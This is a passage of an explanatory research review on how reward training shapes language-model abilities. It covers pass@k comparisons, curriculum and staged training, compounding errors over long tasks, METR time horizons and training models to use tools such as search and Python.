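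According to the fitted formula, the share of computing for reward training that gives the best accuracy on one attempt rises from about 20% for a model with 50 million weights to about 28% for one with 680 million. In the larger models, however, pass@16 hardly changed during reward training and sometimes fell slightly. More pretraining was often a better way to raise it.

Shen and colleagues looked at individual moves to find out why. On easy puzzles, reward training mainly raised the probability of correct moves that were already likely. On hard puzzles, it sometimes lifted a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three, but it also raised the probability of wrong moves that were already likely. Together, these changes can raise pass@1 while leaving pass@16 nearly unchanged.

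The exponent describing the change varied a good deal between positions, and a single exponent fitted the results only moderately well. If reward training had only sharpened the model's preferences, one exponent would have described the change in every position, as in the power distribution that *Reasoning with Sampling* used. This is evidence that reward training does more than sharpen. However, the researchers' description of the low-probability moves as "nearly absent" overstates their rarity, since a move with a probability of 5% has a 56% chance of appearing at least once in 16 attempts. The researchers also compared the reward-trained model with the model after SFT, not with the pretrained model.

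After reward training, the models also considered more alternatives and better moves in their written continuations, but they did not look further ahead. They still had trouble finding continuations of more than five moves.

### Longer training and help from a teacher

If learning is limited by how rarely the model succeeds, longer training may help by giving successes more time to accumulate. Abdulsalam cites *ProRL* (2025) as evidence that prolonged reward training can uncover behaviour that extensive sampling from the base model does not. But when Wu and colleagues, four of whom had also worked on *ProRL*, tested a model from the same line, they found that it had gained the ability to solve some problems and lost the ability to solve a larger number.

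Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave the model help with problems at the edge of its ability. They trained in three rounds, each of which had the same steps:

1. The model attempts every training problem up to 256 times, and the researchers sort the problems by how many attempts it needs.
2. They pick between 20 and 43 problems that it solves only rarely or not at all, get a teacher model to write solutions, and fine-tune the model on them.
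3. They choose a range of difficulty that still gives enough successes to learn from, and train with GRPO.

They tried this on five models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families, some of them already instruction-tuned, and tested the results on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500. On average, pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, while ordinary reward training lowered it by 0.5. In total, the five starting models failed to solve 538 problems within 256 attempts. The trained models could solve 226 of these, but they failed on 350 problems overall, including 38 that the starting models could solve.

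This is a much better balance of gains and losses than Wu and colleagues found. But it does not show what rewards can do alone, because the teacher's solutions brought in outside information. Cai and colleagues compared their method with ordinary reward training, but not with fine-tuning on the teacher's solutions alone, so we don't know how much each part contributed.

Some of the scores may also be unreliable. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a model built for reasoning, solved none of the AIME 2024 problems on its first attempt and only 16.7% within 256 attempts. It may have run out of space or formatted its answers incorrectly. If so, some of the gain could come from fixing those problems. Two tables also report different pass@1 scores for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500 after the curriculum. One gives 63.9%, while the other gives 46.1% and lists 63.9% as pass@2.

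### Starting reward training during pretraining

Developers usually apply rewards only after pretraining and SFT. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) tested whether this order affects what rewards can teach. They pretrained a model with one billion weights on 50 billion tokens and saved copies along the way. They then trained the copies with rewards alone, SFT alone, or SFT followed by rewards.

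After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, reward training raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%, and it also raised pass@32 substantially. When SFT came first, SFT raised pass@32, and the reward training that followed raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the narrowing reported in earlier studies comes from the SFT stage, which shows the model solutions to the same problems and leaves less need for exploration.

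SFT cannot be the only cause. Yue and colleagues applied GRPO directly to the base version of Qwen2.5-7B and still saw pass@256 fall. In Cai and colleagues' experiments, ordinary reward training also lowered that model's pass@256 on AIME 2024, from 40.0% to 26.7%. Qwen2.5-7B was far stronger when its reward training began, so there was less room for gains at large *k*. Bansal and colleagues also stopped at 32 attempts, whereas the base models in Yue and colleagues' experiments sometimes needed hundreds to catch up.

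Early reward training was also unreliable. For some copies pretrained on 4 billion to 10 billion tokens, success depended on the random seed, and the main results include only the runs that succeeded. Early reward training was also less effective on the harder MATH problems. A larger model, with four billion weights, started with higher scores but did not gain more from rewards. Adding 10 billion tokens rich in maths and reasoning to the smaller model's pretraining increased the gain considerably. Sampling more attempts per problem during reward training did not change the final result.

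SFT on all the solutions in the training set, an average of 23 per problem, still gave a higher pass@8 and pass@32 than reward training. With only one solution per problem, reward training gave a higher pass@1 than SFT and performed about as well on the other measures. Averaging the SFT and reward-training updates at every step produced the highest pass@32 of any method that used one solution per problem, but lowered pass@1 somewhat.

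### The base-model barrier

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, prove how much harder reward training becomes when the base model has almost no chance of success. In their simplified setting, every prompt has exactly one correct response of *N* tokens, and each token has *k* possible values. The model earns a reward only if the whole response is correct. Training adjusts only a final linear layer. The proof also assumes that some setting of that layer separates each correct token from the wrong ones by a margin of at least γ.

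If the base model gives the correct responses a probability of at least α, the number of responses that training has to check to bring the error down to ε is roughly:

(1/α + 1/ε) / γ²

This leaves out logarithmic factors. For a model that succeeds 0.2% of the time, 1/α is 500, which is manageable. For a model that does no better than random guessing, 1/α is *k*^*N*. In one simulation, *N* was 128 and *k* was 32, so *k*^*N* was about 5 × 10¹⁹², which is more attempts than any amount of computing could cover.

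This barrier depends on the base model's chance of success on its hardest prompts, which its average accuracy does not show. Suppose the model has a reasonable chance of success on 95% of prompts but only a random chance on the other 5%. Reward training can efficiently reduce the overall error to about 5%, but going much lower may take a number of checks that grows exponentially with *N*. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu measure this with the likelihood quantile, the probability of success below which a given share of prompts falls. They also prove that better pretraining algorithms cannot generally avoid the problem. In the worst case, a base model needs about as many labelled examples to get a usable chance on the hard prompts as it would need to solve them outright.

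If a checker can confirm after every token that the response is still correct, the model can find the right tokens one at a time. The main term then grows with *N* × *k* instead of *k*^*N*, which in the simulation is 4,096. As the theory predicts, on four groups of simulated prompts where the base model's chance of success was below one in a trillion, rewards for the final answer made no difference, while rewards for each token raised the success rate. But developers rarely have a perfect checker for every step of an argument.

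The barrier is a worst-case result, so it shows only that some tasks need exponentially many checks. Yuan and colleagues' model learned from successes on pairs and could then solve longer combinations because the same procedure works for both. Real problems also usually have many correct solutions, which makes a first success more likely. The proof covers only changes to the last layer, while reward training normally changes the whole network.

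Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also compared Qwen3-8B-Base with its post-trained version on MATH-500. Post-training raised the success rate on many problems, but neither model solved any of the hardest ones in 64 attempts per problem. This fits the theory, but a model that fails 64 times could still have a success rate of nearly 5%, so we can't tell much from this comparison about what either model could do with thousands of attempts.

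### When training sharpens and when it adds

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in problem difficulty and the number of attempts allowed. Suppose reward training raises a model's success rate from 20% to 90% on easy problems and from 0.1% to 10% on hard ones. With 256 attempts per problem, the model could already solve almost all the easy problems before training, so pass@256 barely changes and training seems only to make an existing ability more reliable. On the hard problems, pass@256 rises from 23% to nearly 100%, which looks like a new ability. With 8,192 attempts, pass@k is close to 100% before and after training on both easy and hard problems, so training no longer seems to have added an ability.

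Sharpening is therefore the likely result when the starting model can already solve most test problems within the chosen number of attempts. This was true of Qu's model with 300 combined examples and of many of the benchmark problems Yue and colleagues used. Pass@k can even fall if training makes wrong answers more likely on hard problems, as it did in chess.

Reward training is more likely to extend what a model can do when the model already knows the individual steps, produces complete solutions only rarely during training, and trains on problems that require combining the steps. The gains are clearest on tests that are harder than the training problems but built from the same parts, which is how Yuan and colleagues tested their model. If the model never succeeds in training, rewards for final answers have no effect until it gets easier problems, credit for partial progress, or solutions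 from another source.

These conditions come mostly from studies of small models and artificial tasks. They are much harder to check in a leading model, because outsiders do not know which steps it learned in pretraining or how often it succeeded at the start of reward training.

OpenAI and DeepSeek have published comparisons of base and trained models, for GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero respectively, but neither comparison covers large numbers of attempts. Alibaba has released both the base and trained versions of Qwen3-8B, so anyone can test them. If a company keeps its base model private, only the company can make that comparison.

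Nobody outside the companies can say how much reward training contributed to the mathematical results that AI models produced in 2026. That would require comparing the final models with their base models on the same problems and with the same large budget. Proofs would suit this test well because a computer can check them and a model is very unlikely to guess a correct one.

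## How does training lengthen the tasks a model can carry through?

Many useful tasks, such as fixing a bug in a large program, take dozens or hundreds of steps that depend on one another. A model can be good at each step and still rarely complete the task, because one mistake can ruin the steps that follow. Researchers call the length of task a model can complete its horizon, and measure it in dependent steps or in the time a skilled person would need. Training could lengthen the horizon by making each step more reliable. It could also teach the model to keep track of intermediate results, or to notice and correct its mistakes.

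### How small errors add up

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability *p*, its errors are independent, and any error ruins the task. Its chance of completing *n* steps is then *p*^*n*. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve this for the number of steps *H* at which the success rate falls to *s*:

*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

| Accuracy per step | Steps at even odds | Success on 100 steps | Success on 1,000 steps |
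|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 0.003% | almost zero |
| 99% | 69 | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 99% | 90% |

Raising a model's success rate per step from 99% to 99.9% raises its success rate on a 1,000-step task from 0.004% to 37%. In 256 attempts, the less reliable model would have about a 1% chance of finishing even once. By Li and Liu's definition, training that made this improvement would create a capability at a budget of 256 attempts, although the model could already carry out every step. If software could check each step, the less reliable model could also finish by repeating the few steps it got wrong.

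Tests of short tasks can therefore hide progress on long ones. The horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so it doubles whenever the error rate halves. Raising per-step accuracy from 98% to 99% lengthens the horizon from 34 steps to 69, and raising it again to 99.5% lengthens the horizon to 138. On a test of single steps, the second improvement would look half as large as the first.

### Why errors are not independent

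In *H1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption of independence by chaining GSM8K problems so that each needed the answer to the one before. In one chain, a babysitter's pay sets the price of a wallet, and the money still needed for the wallet sets the length of a letter. The model then has to work out how many pages the letter writer writes in a year, and it will get this wrong if it miscalculates the babysitter's pay.

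The starting model was Qwen2.5-3B Instruct, a small model that Alibaba had already instruction-tuned. It solved 82.79% of single problems, but only 35.06% of two-problem chains and 20.07% of three-problem chains. If its errors were independent, it would have solved 68.54% and 56.75% of the chains. Assuming it solved the first problem in a chain as often as it solved single problems, it solved the second only about 42% of the time after getting the first right.

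Motwani and colleagues account for the shortfall with an extra factor:

*s*ⱼ = *p* × σⱼ × *s*ⱼ₋₁

Here *s*ⱼ is the chance that every answer up to problem *j* is correct, and *p* is the model's accuracy on a single problem. σⱼ stands for skills that matter only in longer tasks, such as carrying a result forward and using it in the right place. For the second problem, σ is about 0.51.

Some of the shortfall may come from how they built the chains. Inserting an earlier answer changed the numbers in the later problems, which could have made them harder. They also chained problems from the MATH benchmark for a model with seven billion weights, this time keeping the original numbers. That model solved 74.0% of single problems, so if its success on each problem were independent of the others, it would solve 54.8% of chains of two and 30.0% of chains of four. It solved 52.6% and 26.0%, much closer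 to the prediction, although it fell 11 points short on chains of three.

Sinha and colleagues found a different source of dependence, using a task that needs no planning. They gave models a dictionary of common five-letter words, each paired with a number from −99 to 99. On each turn, they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best model, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without an error in less than half its runs. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have completed about 69 turns without an error in half its runs.

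To find out why accuracy fell, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns. Even when that record contained only correct answers, the models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the text was part of the problem. Accuracy fell further when the researchers added mistakes to the record, an effect they call self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion weights remained accurate with a long, correct record but still became less accurate when it contained errors. One likely reason is that pretraining teaches a model to continue text as it began, so another wrong answer is a natural continuation of a series of wrong answers.

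When Qwen3 models reasoned before answering, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even if every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Alibaba had trained these models with reinforcement learning, which may have made them aim for a correct answer instead of a likely continuation. But their reasoning from earlier turns was also removed from the record, and they did not refer back to their earlier answers. Removing the history reduced self-conditioning in models that did not reason, so the experiment does not show how much reinforcement learning contributed to the stable accuracy.

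Reasoning also increased how many additions a model could do in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without it, models as large as DeepSeek-V3 managed no more than six. DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek trained from the same base model, managed more than 100, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. Under the formula, the last two scores correspond to per-step accuracies of about 99.95% and 99.99%. Some of R1's advantage came from writing out the work, since models without reasoning training also improved when prompted to write out theirs.

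Real tasks differ from this one in ways that could make them harder or easier. An agent has to choose among many possible actions, but it can often follow more than one plan and undo a mistake. The formula and the test both leave out self-correction.

### Training on longer and longer chains

Motwani and colleagues then tried to use rewards to lengthen the tasks the model could carry through. They trained it first on single problems, then on chains of two, and so on up to five. Each stage had 200 updates, with 16 attempts per problem and a reward only for the correct final answer. Each later stage started from the best version so far. For comparison, they used the same amount of computing to train on single problems only, on chains of five only, and on a random mixture of lengths.

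| Training | One problem | Chain of two | Chain of three | Chain of four | Chain of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8% | 35.1% | 20.1% | 6.7% | 3.6% |
| Single problems only | 86.8% | 37.1% | 21.4% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Chains of five only | 82.7% | 43.4% | 20.4% | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| Mixed lengths | 82.8% | 12.7% | 2.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Lengths raised in stages | 86.0% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 18.8% | 9.8% |

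Training on single problems improved accuracy on them but barely affected the chains. Training in stages improved accuracy on single problems by only three points, yet it raised the model's estimated success on the second problem, after a correct first answer, from 42% to 68%. Most of the gain on chains therefore came from handling the connection between problems, which the single problems never required.

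The stages work because each one raises the model's success rate on the next. Training on chains of up to four raised the success rate on chains of five from 3.6% to 9.2%, before the model had trained on any chains of that length. If all chains of five were equally hard, the share of groups of 16 attempts with at least one success would rise from 44% to 79%.

In a simplified mathematical model, Motwani and colleagues show that the number of attempts needed per update grows exponentially with chain length when a model trains directly on the longest chains, but only linearly when it trains in stages. Rewarding each correct step would help about as much as training in stages, which fits Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's result for token-by-token rewards.

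The proof assumes that each length uses its own weights, apart from a shared set for solving single problems, but real networks do not divide their weights this way. The proof predicts that training on mixed lengths should be slower than training in stages, but not that it should make the model worse. The model trained on mixed lengths did far worse on chains than the starting model, so poor training settings may have exaggerated the advantage of stages.

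The researchers also tested chains of six, seven and eight problems, longer than any in training. With one attempt, the starting model solved between 0% and 0.8% of them, and the model trained in stages solved between 2.2% and 3.5%. With 128 attempts, the model trained in stages still solved clearly more, while a model trained only on single problems did no better than the starting model. The researchers conclude that the training taught new abilities, which is a fair description of the results at 128 attempts. But the starting model was already instruction-tuned, so the results do not show what its base model could do.

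Some of the improvement carried over to other tests. The table compares training in stages with ordinary reward training on single GSM8K problems.

| Test | Starting model | Single-problem rewards | Rewards in stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.2% | 66.2% | 69.2% |
| GSM-Symbolic P2 (harder versions of GSM8K problems) | 43.1% | 47.6% | 52.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 5.1% | 6.9% | 10.5% |
| Propositional logic puzzles | 22.9% | 12.4% | 47.1% |
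| LongBench-v2 (questions about long documents) | 35.0% | 35.3% | 37.9% |

The AIME score doubled, but the test has 30 problems, so the model went from about one and a half correct answers per attempt to about three. Scores on geometry and on a simulation game fell by about one point each. The method also worked on Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, whose accuracy on chains of two rose from 11.8% to 35.3%. The seven-billion-weight model gained much less. Its accuracy on chains of two was already close to the level predicted if errors were independent.

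### When the only reward comes at the end

Software agents face a harder version of the same problem, because nobody can assemble their tasks as neatly from short ones. An agent may search for information, edit a file and run a test before it learns whether it succeeded. Most training gives it one reward at the end, and Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Outcomes to Actions* why that reward becomes less informative as the number of turns grows.

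Because GRPO scores only whole attempts, an agent that takes 19 useful actions and then makes a fatal mistake becomes less likely to repeat any of the 20. The group average is also a poor estimate of the agent's chance of reaching the right answer partway through a task, since that chance is much higher after a successful search and much lower after a failed one. Jiang and colleagues found that GRPO became unstable as interactions lengthened, with rewards sometimes collapsing suddenly. PPO was steadier because it trains a second network to estimate the agent's prospects at each point, but it learned more slowly. Their own method gives extra credit to actions similar in meaning to those in successful attempts.

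If every attempt fails, better ways of assigning credit do not help much. In *Environments as Scaffold*, Yuan, Jin and Cao (2026) studied this problem in SciWorld, a text-based simulation where an agent carries out elementary science experiments. They limited the agent to 15 actions and started from reasoning versions of Qwen3 that Alibaba had already tuned. The four-billion-weight model succeeded only 3.9% of the time at first, but that was often enough for ordinary GRPO to raise its success rate to 28.9%. The same method raised the eight-billion-weight model's rate from 21.9% to 43.8%.

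The researchers then changed the simulation to give the agent more help. In the first half of training, the simulation sometimes suggested a valid next action early in an attempt, and in the second half, it sometimes gave more detail about the agent's progress later on. They always tested on separate tasks without this help. With GRPO, the smaller model's success rate rose further, from 28.9% to 34.4%. Across two models, three training algorithms and a second benchmark for using software tools, the average gain over ordinary reward training was 2.8 points.

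That is small compared with the gain from ordinary reward training, and small differences are less certain because the researchers recorded the best score each run reached in repeated tests. The hints also lowered one model's score on requests that left out essential information, from 41% to 34%. Yuan, Jin and Cao suggest that the hints had taught the model to carry on when it should have asked the user a question.

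### METR's time horizon

In work on real software, nobody can count the steps in advance, because two people may divide the same job differently. METR uses human working time instead. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, on which METR expects the agent to succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. Skilled professionals work through more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. An agent normally attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

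success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

METR (2026) gives the 80% time horizon as *h* × (1/4)^(1/β), where *h* is the 50% time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks take humans longer. If β is 1, an agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours has an 80% horizon of two hours.

The horizon describes the difficulty of the work, not how long the agent runs. Agents usually finish several times faster than people. The people METR timed were new to each task, so a two-hour horizon means two hours of work for a freelancer or a new employee, not for someone who knows the project.

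Compounding errors explain only part of these results. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. If every attempt had had an even chance of success, all six attempts at a task would have had the same outcome only about 3% of the time. Most of the variation was therefore between tasks GPT-5 could do reliably and tasks it could not do at all, so a longer horizon can reflect new skills as well as fewer errors.

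Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists METR's estimates for several leading models.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and that growth might have accelerated in 2024. Lee's figures imply a doubling about every six months from GPT-4 to o1, and every three to four months from o1 to Claude Opus 4.6. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. But even a 5-hour horizon would mean a doubling time of under five months since o1, if the estimate for o1 is right.

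By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which used much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at work that needs judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

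Horizons also appear to be much shorter on everyday work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared figures for research tasks inside OpenAI and Google with forecasts that convert general benchmark scores into METR horizons. At an 80% success rate, the forecasts were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. These forecasts are not METR's measurements, but METR also reports that agents do worse on messy tasks and on tasks where people judge the whole result instead of a program checking it.

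### What made horizons grow faster?

The acceleration came around the time OpenAI and others began to train reasoning models with large-scale reinforcement learning, and the training may have contributed to it. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) treats reinforcement learning as having made progress easier, separately from any increase in research effort. The timing supports this view, but horizons had been growing since 2019, long before these models existed, and several other things changed after 2024.

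Part of the apparent growth may come from how METR measures it. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that take people two minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. This could explain much of the growth between GPT-4 and o1, but not the faster growth after o1, whose horizon was already 40 minutes.

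Larger model size and better pretraining may also lengthen the tasks a model can carry through. In Sinha and colleagues' running-total task, larger models stayed accurate for many more turns, even when smaller ones were almost perfect on the first turn. Developers, including NVIDIA, have also begun to include records of agents at work in training before SFT, so an agent may have some of its skill before reward training begins.

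Better scaffolds have probably contributed less than training to the length of tasks models can complete. In METR's GPT-4 experiment, OpenAI's post-training had a much larger effect than METR's additional tools. But scaffolds have improved since then, and METR chooses a suitable one for each model it tests, so the published time horizons include the scaffolds' contribution.

The effect of reward training is hardest to separate from the effect of using more computing per task, because the training is partly what causes the extra computing. Reasoning models write far more before they act, and Sinha and colleagues found that this greatly increased the number of steps they could complete, while taking a majority vote among separate attempts helped only slightly. Extra computing therefore helps most when the model can use a long chain of reasoning well, which reward training encourages. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's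 answers, for example, grew longer during training.

More recently, AI systems have begun to speed up AI research. METR found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (summarised in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). It guessed that AI caused "perhaps ≈80%" of the acceleration (reported in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). Outsiders cannot check this closely, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The estimate also concerns progress after October 2025, so it cannot explain why horizons had begun to grow faster before then. And the AI systems may have contributed partly by improving reward training.

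The pattern of gains is some further evidence that reward training has helped. Newsroom America's report notes that models have improved most in coding and maths, where a program can check the answer, and less where success is vague or slow to confirm. Reward training would produce this pattern, but so would developers' general focus on coding, and checkable tasks are also the easiest to measure. Reward training has probably contributed a good deal to the faster growth, but these results don't show how much. To find out, a developer would have to measure the same model's time horizon before and after reward training, with the same scaffold and token limit.

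## How does training turn access to tools into ability?

An agent completes a long software task mostly through tools. Connecting a tool to a model takes only some software and a few lines of instructions, but models differ widely in how well they use tools. A tool can also help a model reach answers it could not produce by itself. When a score rises after training with tools, the gain may therefore come from the tool, the training or both.

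### Calls, results and next steps

Agents need a scaffold, the software that runs their tools. Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, trained models to use a search engine through a simple loop:

1. The model reasons about the question and writes a search query between two markers.
2. The software pauses the model, runs the search and adds three passages to the text.
3. The model continues from there. It either searches again or gives its answer between another pair of markers.
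4. If it does neither, the software inserts a line saying that the action was incorrect, and the model tries again.

The loop ends when the model answers or reaches a limit on the number of actions. In training, the model earned a reward only if its answer exactly matched the correct one. The researchers excluded the retrieved passages from the updates because the model did not write them. When they included those passages, the average score across seven tests was 34.3% instead of 43.1%.

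Some questions require several searches in sequence. To find the nationality of a film's director, a model can search for the film, read the director's name and then search for that name. It cannot write the second query until it has the result of the first. If the model may search only once per attempt and each attempt starts afresh, it can find the director's name a thousand times without ever finding the nationality. It will succeed only if it can supply one of the two facts from its training or by guessing, or if its one search happens to return the page that gives the nationality.

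### Tool use in Llama 2-Chat

The idea that alignment training alone might produce tool use goes back at least to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on the model family of that name. Meta tuned the chat version with SFT and RLHF without labelling any examples of tool use, but the paper concludes that tool use "can spontaneously emerge from alignment in a zero-shot manner", meaning without examples in the prompt.

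The evidence was limited. Meta published one conversation in which the model used several tools in sequence, apparently working out what each did from its name and description. Meta also gave the model a calculator and tested it on three sets of arithmetic word problems, where it scored 67.1%, 69.2% and 82.4%, compared with 40.4%, 29.4% and 44.0% for *Toolformer* (2023), an earlier system trained to call tools.

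But Toolformer was a tuned version of GPT-J, an older model, so better pretraining could explain the difference. Meta did not report how Llama 2-Chat did without the calculator, or how the base model did with it. *Toolformer*'s experiments included a version with the tools switched off. Without such comparisons, the scores don't show that the calculator helped or that alignment training was the cause. A base model with a few examples in its prompt might have done as well.

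Later results make the claim look doubtful as a general rule. *Self-Training Large Language Models for Tool-Use Without Demonstrations* (2025) describes a test of Llama 3 8B Instruct, which the researchers had not tuned for tools. The model sometimes called a calculator correctly, but its overall performance dropped when it was allowed to use tools. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta explicitly trained its next generation of models to use tools, starting with single calls, then tool use in conversation, and finally tasks with several calls.

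Much stronger models can have the same problem. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Python to Qwen3 models that Alibaba had already trained to reason at length, and tested them on BeyondAIME, a set of hard maths problems. Accuracy fell from 54.3% to 50.3% for the model with four billion weights, and from 66.0% to 58.0% for the one with 30 billion. The smaller model called Python about once in every 14 attempts and the larger one almost never did, so merely offering the tool seems to have made their reasoning worse. A version of the larger model without the long reasoning used Python more than once per attempt, and its accuracy fell further, from 51.3% to 39.5%.

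### What a tool adds in principle

Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, argue that a tool strictly enlarges what a model can produce. They were responding to the argument in *The Invisible Leash?* that reward training cannot take a model outside its starting support. They count a solution as within a model's reach if the model gives it a probability of at least ε, a small threshold. Their proof uses a random oracle, an imaginary machine that returns a random string of *m* bits for each input, and the same string whenever that input is repeated.

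1. Take a problem whose solution includes the machine's output for some input.
2. A model connected to the machine can ask for the output and copy it.
3. A model without the machine can only guess, and its guess is right with probability 2^(−*m*).
4. If the two models are otherwise identical, the text-only model's chance of producing the whole solution is the connected model's chance multiplied by 2^(−*m*). With 256 bits, that factor is about 1 in 10⁷⁷.
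5. There is therefore a threshold ε that the connected model meets and the text-only model does not.
6. The connected model can also ignore the machine, so it can still produce every solution that the text-only model can.

The first five steps are sound, and they match common experience. A model cannot determine the contents of an unopened file through reasoning alone. Lin and Xu informally extend the argument to search engines, whose results a model without search would have to guess word by word.

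Step 6 is weaker because it shows only that the connected model can give every text-only solution some probability. In practice, that probability may not stay above ε. When Cheng and colleagues tuned the smaller Qwen3 model only on solutions that used Python, its accuracy without Python fell from 54.3% to 34.1%. The model kept writing programs it could not run and made up their output. Mixing text-only solutions into the training data brought accuracy back up to 49.0%.

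A second argument is that code can be much shorter than prose. A program that checks ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens to write, while describing each check in words would take millions. For any limit on tokens, some procedures therefore fit as code but not as prose. This is a practical advantage, but the theorem is about how many procedures fit, not how many problems a model can solve. A text-only model can't add the numbers from one to ten million one by one, but it can get the same sum from the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2.

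Neither argument depends on training. A tool expands what any model can do, even an untrained one, as long as the model sometimes calls it correctly. The proof assumes that the model has a reasonable probability of making the right call, but the Qwen3 results show that this isn't guaranteed.

Lin and Xu also experimented with Qwen3-8B, which Alibaba had already post-trained. They gave it Python, trained it with rewards on 10,000 maths problems, and compared it with the original model working in text.

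| Test | Text only, pass@1 | With Python and training, pass@1 | Text only, pass@256 | With Python and training, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 63.3% | 78.3% | 90.0% | 96.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 51.8% | 68.4% | 86.7% | 96.7% |
| Omni-MATH, 512 hard problems | 35.9% | 51.3% | 68.4% | 82.0% |

Unlike most of the models that Yue and colleagues tested, the trained model stayed ahead of the original model at every number of attempts. It solved 15.4% of the Omni-MATH problems where the original failed in all 256 attempts, and the reverse happened on only 1.8%. Even on the problems that another language model rated least suited to computation, it led by about nine points at 256 attempts. Lin and Xu found that it used code to test guesses and search for patterns as well as to do arithmetic.

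These are large gains for the whole system, but the two systems differ in both tool and training, so the table does not show how much each contributed.

### Separating the tool from the training

A fair test compares four versions: the starting model with and without the tool, and the trained model with and without it. *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) reports such a test with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model whose pretraining included a good deal of code. In the versions with the tool, software ran the model's Python code and returned the output. For the base model, the researchers just added an instruction to the prompt saying it could write code.

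On four sets of competition problems, the base and trained models with Python both reached clearly higher pass@k than the versions without it. At large *k*, the base model with Python did best of all. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern for reasoning in text, without tools. Python let the models solve more problems, and reward training made them more likely to find the solutions in a few attempts. The trained model also did much worse when the researchers stopped running its code, so it had come to depend on the tool.

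On this evidence, the advantage Lin and Xu reported at 256 attempts could have come largely from Python. But the four-way test used a different model, which was unusually likely to write code. A model that rarely calls tools would gain less from access alone.

In *ReTool*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how much training can add for a user who asks only once. They started from Qwen2.5-32B Instruct, which Alibaba had already instruction-tuned. They used SFT on worked solutions in which code replaced manual calculations, then rewarded the model for correct answers while it worked with Python. They also trained a parallel version in both ways using only text.

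| Version | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.7% | 11.9% |
| SFT and rewards, text only | 40.0% | 36.7% |
| SFT with Python | 40.9% | 34.5% |
| SFT and rewards with Python | 67.0% | 49.3% |

Reward training with Python raised accuracy 26 points above SFT alone on the first test and 15 points on the second. It took 400 steps, compared with more than 1,000 for the text-only version. The researchers did not test the starting model with Python, and they report accuracy on single attempts, so the gains could come from eliciting abilities the model already had.

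Changes in the model's behaviour suggest how it improved. Feng and colleagues found that, by the end of reward training, about 98% of its answers contained code and its programs were nearly five times as long. Its overall answers had shrunk from about 10,000 tokens to 6,000 because code replaced long calculations. It also began to call Python earlier in its reasoning. When a program failed because a function was undefined, the model read the error message and rewrote the program, although none of its training examples were written to teach this.

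*Search-R1* bears more directly on what a base model can learn, because Jin and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B with rewards and no demonstrations. The trained model averaged 43.1% across the seven question-answering tests, compared with 27.6% when trained with the same rewards but no search engine. The researchers used the instruction-tuned version for the comparisons without reward training, because the base model did not follow their instructions. That version scored 18.1% from memory and 20.6% when prompted to reason and run its own searches, but 30.4% when software searched for the question once and gave it the results.

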